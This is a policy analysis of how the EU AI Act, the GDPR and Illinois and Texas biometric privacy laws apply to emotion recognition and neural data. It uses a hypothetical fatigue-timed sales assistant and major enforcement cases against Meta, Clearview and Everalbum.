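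The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash too quickly for people to notice. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* pointed out that many scientists doubt such cues change behaviour. The wider category of manipulative techniques matters more for the loop. The Commission includes highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, if they influence the person enough to cause significant harm. It also includes techniques that an AI system learns by itself. For example, a chatbot rewarded for making sales might learn that tired people buy more, even if nobody told it to look for them.

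Significant harm may be the hardest condition to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under Recital 29, harm can also build up over time. But the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", so a trivial loss to each of a million people may not count, however large the total.

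A reasonable argument for a high threshold is that most advertising tries to influence people, so a vague ban with very large fines could deter lawful marketing. The Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high. However, a high threshold also allows a company to secretly manipulate customers if it harms each of them only a little, unless another law forbids it.

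### Emotions, intentions and the exclusion of fatigue

Article 5(1)(f) bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce this ban, a regulator doesn't have to prove harm or a distorted decision. The Commission reads "workplace" as covering job applicants and self-employed people, whereas AB 1883 excludes independent contractors and probably applicants. Article 5(1)(f) bars a call centre from using AI to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The Commission also considers it unlawful for a school to use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention, which would probably rule out AI headbands like the ones Chinese schools tried.

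The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Commission thinks it covers intentions too. The examples in the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, include happiness, shame and amusement but nothing clearly an intention, so it is uncertain whether an intention to speak, buy something or resign would count.

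The Act's definition of biometric data is broader than the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it doesn't require the data to identify anyone. Software that guesses the mood of an unnamed passer-by can therefore count as emotion recognition. The Commission lists EEG, heartbeats and eye tracking among the possible sources of biometric data. Companies could argue for a narrower reading, since Recital 14 of the Act says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. But the same recital mentions recognising emotions as a use of biometric data, which supports the broader reading.

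The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so employers can use devices that warn tired drivers. The Commission says employers that rely on the safety exception to monitor emotions may not use the data for anything else, including assessing performance. But a fatigue monitor doesn't need the exception, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. A European trucking company that used drowsiness alarms to set bonuses would probably not break Article 5(1)(f), and its drivers would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR.

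Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight, among other duties. A lie detector at a border would normally be high-risk if it met the definition of emotion recognition.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will now apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027 and to AI in some regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but leaves people less protected from systems already in use. The amendment also added prohibitions, effective 2 December 2026, that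 concern AI-generated sexual images, not emotions or neural data. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, pointed out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover these prohibitions.

In an analysis of how the Act applies to neurotechnology, Elizalde Carranza discussed two other bans that could affect attempts to detect hidden traits or intentions. One forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but still allows AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. The other forbids using biometric data to infer certain characteristics, such as political opinions or sexual orientation. However, the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so intelligence agencies fall outside all of these bans.

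### An assistant that waits until its user is tired

Suppose a company sells a silent speech earpiece with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant estimates fatigue from small changes in the wearer's facial movements. When the wearer seems tired, it offers a subscription for €30. The terms of service mention "personalised offers" but not fatigue. No such product appears to be on sale, but the example shows how the rules interact.

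The rules on emotion recognition wouldn't apply, since fatigue is a physical state. The company would avoid the high-risk duties and the Act's requirement to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. Both would apply if the assistant instead waited until the wearer was sad.

The ban on manipulation is a closer fit. The Commission's guidelines describe as manipulation an advertising system that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A regulator could make the same argument about a system that infers fatigue.

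The company's sales records might help prove that the timing changed people's behaviour. If 4% of users normally accept the offer but 6% do when tired, about a third of the sales to tired users would not have happened if the offer had come at a random moment. The regulator would still have to show that the technique substantially impaired users' ability to make an informed decision. The Commission suggests that regulators normally consider the average person in the affected group, but they can consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

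The case would probably fail because the harm to each customer would be too small. A million offers to tired users would bring 20,000 extra sales, worth €600,000, but each customer would lose only €30. The result could be different if the assistant sold expensive loans or encouraged gambling.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't list tiredness. Some people use silent speech devices because they have lost their voice. The ban could apply if the assistant exploited that disability, but a regulator would again have to show significant harm.

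| Version of the case | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Offers a €30 subscription to tired customers | Probably not banned, because the harm is too small |
| Offers tired customers loans they cannot afford | Possibly banned as harmful manipulation |
| Offers a €30 subscription to sad customers | Probably not banned, but high-risk from December 2027 |
| Tells an employer which workers seem sad | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
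| Warns a tired driver to take a break | Allowed |

Consumer law is better suited to the €30 subscription. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise would not have. It does not require significant harm, according to the Commission's guidelines. The regulator would have to convince a court that secretly waiting for someone to get tired is misleading or aggressive, but not that a €30 loss is serious.

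### How data protection law treats neural data

The GDPR doesn't mention neural data by name. A brain recording linked to a customer's account is personal data, so the ordinary rules apply, including purpose limitation. Stricter rules protect "special categories" of data, which companies can use only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Whether neural data belong there depends on what they reveal and how a company uses them:

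- An EEG that reveals epilepsy is health data.
- Brain signals that a company uses to recognise a particular user are biometric data with special protection.
- A mood or attention score may be neither, unless it reveals something about the person's health or another protected characteristic.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice broadened the special categories of data by holding that data can qualify if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. The ruling helps when software infers an illness from a brain recording, but it helps less when software infers a passing mood, because emotions are not a special category. Delaware's new rule on inferences has a similar limit.

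In the silent speech case, the company needs facial signals so it can turn them into words. Using the same signals to time sales offers is a separate purpose. The company would have to show that this purpose is compatible with the first or find another lawful basis, most likely consent. Consent has to be specific and informed, so a vague reference to "personalised offers" would probably not be enough. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Meta could not use extensive data from outside its social network for personalised advertising without consent. That case concerned online activity, and using signals from someone's face is arguably more intrusive.

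A regulator could penalise the company by showing that it used the data unlawfully, without proving that anyone made a worse decision or lost money. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue for compensation if they suffered damage. The GDPR is therefore a stronger tool than the AI Act against this kind of function creep, provided someone discovers what the assistant is doing.

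### The European ethics group's advice

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the Commission independent advice, argues that protecting data isn't enough. *Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement of 8 September 2026, focuses on what the group calls neuro-AI infrastructures. These include the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. The group warns that such systems could infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback.

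The argument is useful because data law tends to examine each use separately. A headset maker might have valid consent to record attention, train a model and recommend products, even though the three together give it a powerful way to influence customers. The group wants a policy that works across several areas of regulation. It also concedes that the technology is unevenly developed, and says that rules should be proportionate to what it can do now and what it could plausibly do in the future.

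Persuasive chatbots already exist, though no one has yet proven that a neural loop works. Rules that limit hidden persuasion would therefore be useful now, however brain sensors develop. The group's advice doesn't bind the Commission.

### Fines and enforcement so far

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A technology company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €7 billion, while the maximum for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would be €700,000. Each country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so in some countries a police force or state school might face no fine.

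National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. Anyone can complain to them, but the Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue for compensation. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

No fine for breaking the bans appears to have been reported by early December 2026, 22 months after they took effect. Companies may have abandoned some practices to avoid a penalty, but it is hard to tell how often. The lack of fines could also mean that authorities haven't discovered violations.

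Hidden adaptation would be particularly hard to discover, because a customer sees only an offer and not the reason for its timing. Wei and colleagues recommended that systems log which bodily signals a model received, when it received them and what instructions it had for using them. A regulator could learn from such a log that the silent speech assistant was waiting for its user to tire. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but this assistant would probably not be high-risk, so the company might never have to keep one.

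## Illinois and Texas: what it took to enforce biometric privacy law

No authority appears to have fined a company under the AI Act's bans yet, but Illinois and Texas have made companies pay very large sums for misusing biometric data. Illinois's 2008 act lets individuals sue, while only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law. Both laws were almost unused for years, so their history shows what a privacy law needs besides good rules.

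### What the Illinois act requires

In the 2000s companies began testing fingerprint payments in Illinois shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias. One of them, Pay By Touch, went bankrupt, which raised the question of who might buy its customers' fingerprints. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) gives private companies these duties:

- *Notice.* Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long.
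- *Consent.* The person must first sign a written release. An employer can make signing a condition of the job.
- *Retention.* The company must publish a deletion schedule. It must destroy the data once it has fulfilled the original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first.
- *Sale.* The company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with consent. It may disclose them only in limited circumstances, such as with consent or under a warrant.

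The ban on sale is stricter than most neural data laws, which let a company sell recordings if the customer agrees. The act has no separate rule against new uses, but a company that reused fingerprints for a purpose it never disclosed would struggle to show it had given proper notice.

People who win a case can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. They can also recover their legal fees. The fixed sums matter because hardly anyone could prove what the misuse of a thumbprint cost them.

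The act covers only fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it does not apply to EEG recordings. It also exempts state and local government and their contractors, so it does not stop local police from using a face recognition app.

### Two rulings that gave the act its force

Hardly anyone sued under the act before 2015. The amusement park company Six Flags took a boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written notice or consent, and his mother sued although the family had lost no money. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue without having suffered any further loss, because losing control over one's biometric data is itself an injury. The law scholar Woodrow Hartzog, writing in Kak's collection, considered this one of the two cases that best demonstrated the act's importance. By June 2019,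 lawyers had filed more than 300 class actions, many for employees who clocked in by fingerprint.

The second ruling, *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), concerned how to count violations. The fast-food chain White Castle had employees scan their fingerprints at work, and it argued that only the first scan could break the law. The court decided by four votes to three that every scan and every transmission created a new claim. The dissenting judges argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report*.

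An employee who scanned a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts could now claim up to $500,000 for one year of negligent violations. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*, White Castle estimated that a case covering 9,500 current and former employees could cost it more than $17 billion. The company later settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee.

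The court had invited legislators to reconsider the damages, and in August 2024 they amended the law. Repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. The same applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment covers cases already pending when it passed. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that the appeals court also treated the statutory sums as maximums, so a judge can award less or nothing. The ruling does not bind Illinois state courts.

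A large employer can still owe a lot when violations are counted per person. In 2022 a federal court ordered the railway company BNSF to pay $228 million for taking lorry drivers' fingerprints. Tucker Ellis explains that the court counted one violation per driver, at $5,000 each. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages because the act makes them discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

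### What Facebook, Clearview and Apple did

In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which recognised faces in users' photographs and proposed names for them. Illinois users sued, and a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019). A judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021, according to the Associated Press's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit* (2024). About 1.6 million people filed claims and could expect at least $345 each. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition for users who had not opted in.

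In November 2021 Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited wider public concerns and unclear regulation, so the settlement may not have been the only reason. But when it started testing face recognition again in 2024, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois and Texas. This is good evidence that the two states' laws still affect the company.

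Clearview AI copied three billion face images from the web and sold access to a search engine for them. Hartzog noted that in 2020 the company cited the Illinois act as its reason for giving up non-government contracts. The ACLU sued anyway, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed never to offer its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, and not to sell to Illinois agencies, including the police, for five years. Police elsewhere could remain customers, and government use worries many of Clearview's critics.

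Clearview could not afford to pay the plaintiffs in a separate class action. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. They will earn more if Clearview's face search business grows. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected to the deal.

Apple avoided liability because its phones store fingerprint and face data on the device. An Illinois appeals court held in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that the company therefore neither possessed nor collected the data. The ruling gives companies a reason not to hold such data themselves. A neural data law with the same wording might not cover a headset that analysed brain signals on the device and sent its maker only a mood score.

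### Texas: twelve years of silence, then two settlements

Texas's law resembles Illinois's in its main duties. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. Under the Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*, it must also destroy the identifier within a year after that purpose ends. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, five times Illinois's highest fixed sum, but only the attorney general can enforce the law. One bill would have let affected individuals sue for the penalty too, but the legislature has not added that right to the statute.

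Texas's biometric privacy law took effect in April 2009, but the state did not sue anyone under it until February 2022. Attorney General Ken Paxton then accused Meta of capturing the face geometry of millions of Texans without consent through Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature. If a court had counted one violation for each of a million people, the maximum penalty would have been $25 billion. Meta called the case meritless, but in July 2024 it agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Paxton called this the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained.

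In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking and private browsing as well as biometric data. In one of the two lawsuits, about location and browsing data, an appeals court had ruled in January that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Google. Texas was asking the state supreme court to reverse that decision when the two sides settled, according to *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits* (Casady, 2025). Google said the claims were old and concerned "product policies we have long since changed", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025).

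The text of the law barely explains the change, since the penalty and the consent rule were already there in 2009. Three other things made the difference:

- *Staff.* Private law firms did much of the work in return for a share of the proceeds. One firm, Keller Postman, recorded about 28,000 hours on the Meta case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). Few state privacy units could spare that much time for one defendant.
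- *Political will.* Paxton chose to make large technology companies a priority and built up a privacy team. The Texas Attorney General reported in 2025 that it had investigated more than 200 companies in a year and received over 2,000 complaints through a new website.
- *Visible evidence.* Facebook showed users the names it proposed for their friends, so anyone could see that it was recognising faces. The Illinois plaintiffs had also already shown that a case over the feature could succeed.

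Hartzog argued in 2020 that only private lawsuits seemed able to deter companies, because attorneys general have too little money and too many other duties, and regulators are open to political pressure. He pointed out that Facebook's share price rose by 2% after news of the FTC's $5 billion fine. Texas has since weakened his argument by obtaining more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois plaintiffs did. But the private plaintiffs took the risk of suing first, while Facebook was still using face recognition. Texas sued three months after Facebook announced that it was shutting the system down.

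Legislatures can also narrow these laws. Since January 2026, the Texas law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop AI systems, unless a system is used to identify a specific individual. Under this law, a company could therefore train software to infer emotions from face scans without asking the people scanned. If it later used the scans for a commercial purpose outside the exemption, it would again face the law's penalties and have a duty to destroy the scans.

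### Did the lawsuits mainly reward lawyers?

Business groups and their lawyers argue that the Illinois act punishes businesses for missing paperwork. An employee who had willingly used a fingerprint clock for years could sue because the employer had not provided a form, even if no one had stolen or misused the fingerprint. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. District Court Holds That BIPA's Liquidated Damages Are Discretionary* (2023) cites the dissent in *Cothron*, which argued that legislators had not intended "ruinous liability" for businesses.

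Critics can also point to the lawyers' fees. The lawyers in the Illinois Facebook case received $97.5 million. In Texas, two firms billed $136 million for the Meta case, and Keller Postman's share came to about $3,300 an hour before expenses. Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). The Texas fees were about a tenth of each settlement, a modest share for lawyers who would have earned nothing if they had lost. But the settlement money went to the state, so the people whose faces Meta had scanned received no direct payment.

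In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court answered the complaint that companies were being sued over paperwork. It reasoned that once a company has taken a fingerprint without asking, the person has lost the chance to refuse and cannot change the fingerprint afterwards, so the missing form is "no mere 'technicality'". The court also expected compliance to cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. Its reasoning is convincing about consent, but it didn't justify making an employer liable for new damages with every shift. The 2024 amendment ended those repeated damages and kept the right to sue.

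Hartzog had a different criticism, which the amendment does not address. The act relies on informed consent, and companies are good at getting people to agree. An employer that hands out the right form can keep collecting fingerprints indefinitely. Large payments therefore show that companies broke the rules, but not that the rules limit surveillance much.

### Orders to delete the model

A fine may not remove the benefit of unlawful data if the company has already used the data to train software. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't help much either, because the effects of training remain in the model. The FTC addressed this problem in its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever.

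In 2017 Everalbum's app for storing family pictures began to group users' photographs by face. The FTC alleged that the company switched this feature on by default and used millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses as a security product. From May 2018 the company let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union choose whether to turn face recognition on. Users elsewhere got no choice until April 2019. All four places had laws on biometric data, so this is unusually direct evidence that such laws change what companies do.

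The settlement, which the FTC finalised in 2021, required Everalbum to delete three kinds of material:

1. the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
2. the numerical face templates it had made without users' express consent
3. any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos

The company also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. It paid no fine, since the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deceptive practice.

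An order to delete a model can hurt a company more than a fine, because the company loses the product and has to pay to train a new one. It hurts less if the company no longer relies on that model. Everalbum had closed its Ever app and renamed itself Paravision by the time of the settlement, and it said its latest model did not use data from the app's users. Deletion can also be out of proportion to the violation. If a company trained a speech decoder on 10,000 people's brain recordings and lacked proper consent from 50, deleting the decoder could take away a device that patients rely on to speak. A regulator could instead give the company time to retrain the decoder without those 50 people's recordings.

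An order to delete models trained on people's data would suit neural data well, because companies have a strong reason to use old recordings to improve their software. The Chilean judgment against Emotiv required the company to delete what it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, but did not mention models trained on his data. Illinois courts can grant injunctions under the 2008 act, so they might be able to order a company to delete a model.

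### What is missing for neural data

Most of the successful biometric cases began with something that people outside the company could see. Misuse of brain recordings would often give them much less to go on:

| What the company does | Who could notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a measurement without proper consent | The customer or employee | Six Flags, White Castle |
| Shows users the result of its analysis | Any user | Facebook |
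| Sells the results to others | Buyers, and journalists who talk to them | Clearview |
| Trains a product on stored data | Mostly its own staff | Everalbum |
| Draws a new inference from old recordings and keeps it | Mostly its own staff | A headset maker that rescores recordings for signs of depression |

A headset customer knows whether the company asked for consent, so customers could enforce a consent rule for neural data much as employees enforced the fingerprint rule. The last two kinds of misuse are harder to challenge because they can happen entirely on the company's servers. American courts usually let plaintiffs demand internal documents only after they have made a plausible complaint, and a customer who sees nothing unusual lacks the facts to write one.

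This is another argument for punishing breaches that look technical. A customer who could sue over a missing consent form might obtain documents through the lawsuit showing what the company had done with the recordings. Current neural data laws mostly prevent this because they leave enforcement to state officials. Those officials can demand documents without suing first, but they need some reason to investigate one headset maker out of many.

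Another obstacle is that law firms working for a share of the proceeds have much less reason to sue a start-up that might pay in equity, as Clearview did, than to sue Meta or Google. An attorney general who wants a record settlement has the same incentive. Cases may therefore become more attractive once a large company buys the start-up, but by then the start-up may already have reanalysed the recordings.

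Illinois legislators introduced two bills in early 2026 that would let people sue over neural data. Cooley's survey describes both as introduced:

- *SB 2994* would extend the state's genetic privacy law, with damages of at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A company would need separate consent to use data beyond the product's primary purpose. The bill names sellers of consumer neurotechnology among the organisations it covers, so it avoids the gap in Montana's law. But it excludes motor activity and breathing rate, and so probably most silent speech devices.
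- *HB 5179* would require consent to store or transfer neural data, and deletion within 30 days if the person withdrew it. A court would presume at least $10,000 in damage if a company unlawfully passed the data to someone else. However, the bill covers only devices capable of modifying the nervous system's responses, which might leave out a headband that only records.

Under SB 2994, a customer could sue a headset maker that reanalyzed old recordings for a new purpose without consent, but the customer would first have to find out. HB 5179's presumption of damage would not help, because the recordings would never have left the company. Bills will lapse if the Illinois General Assembly has not passed them by the end of its two-year term in January 2027.
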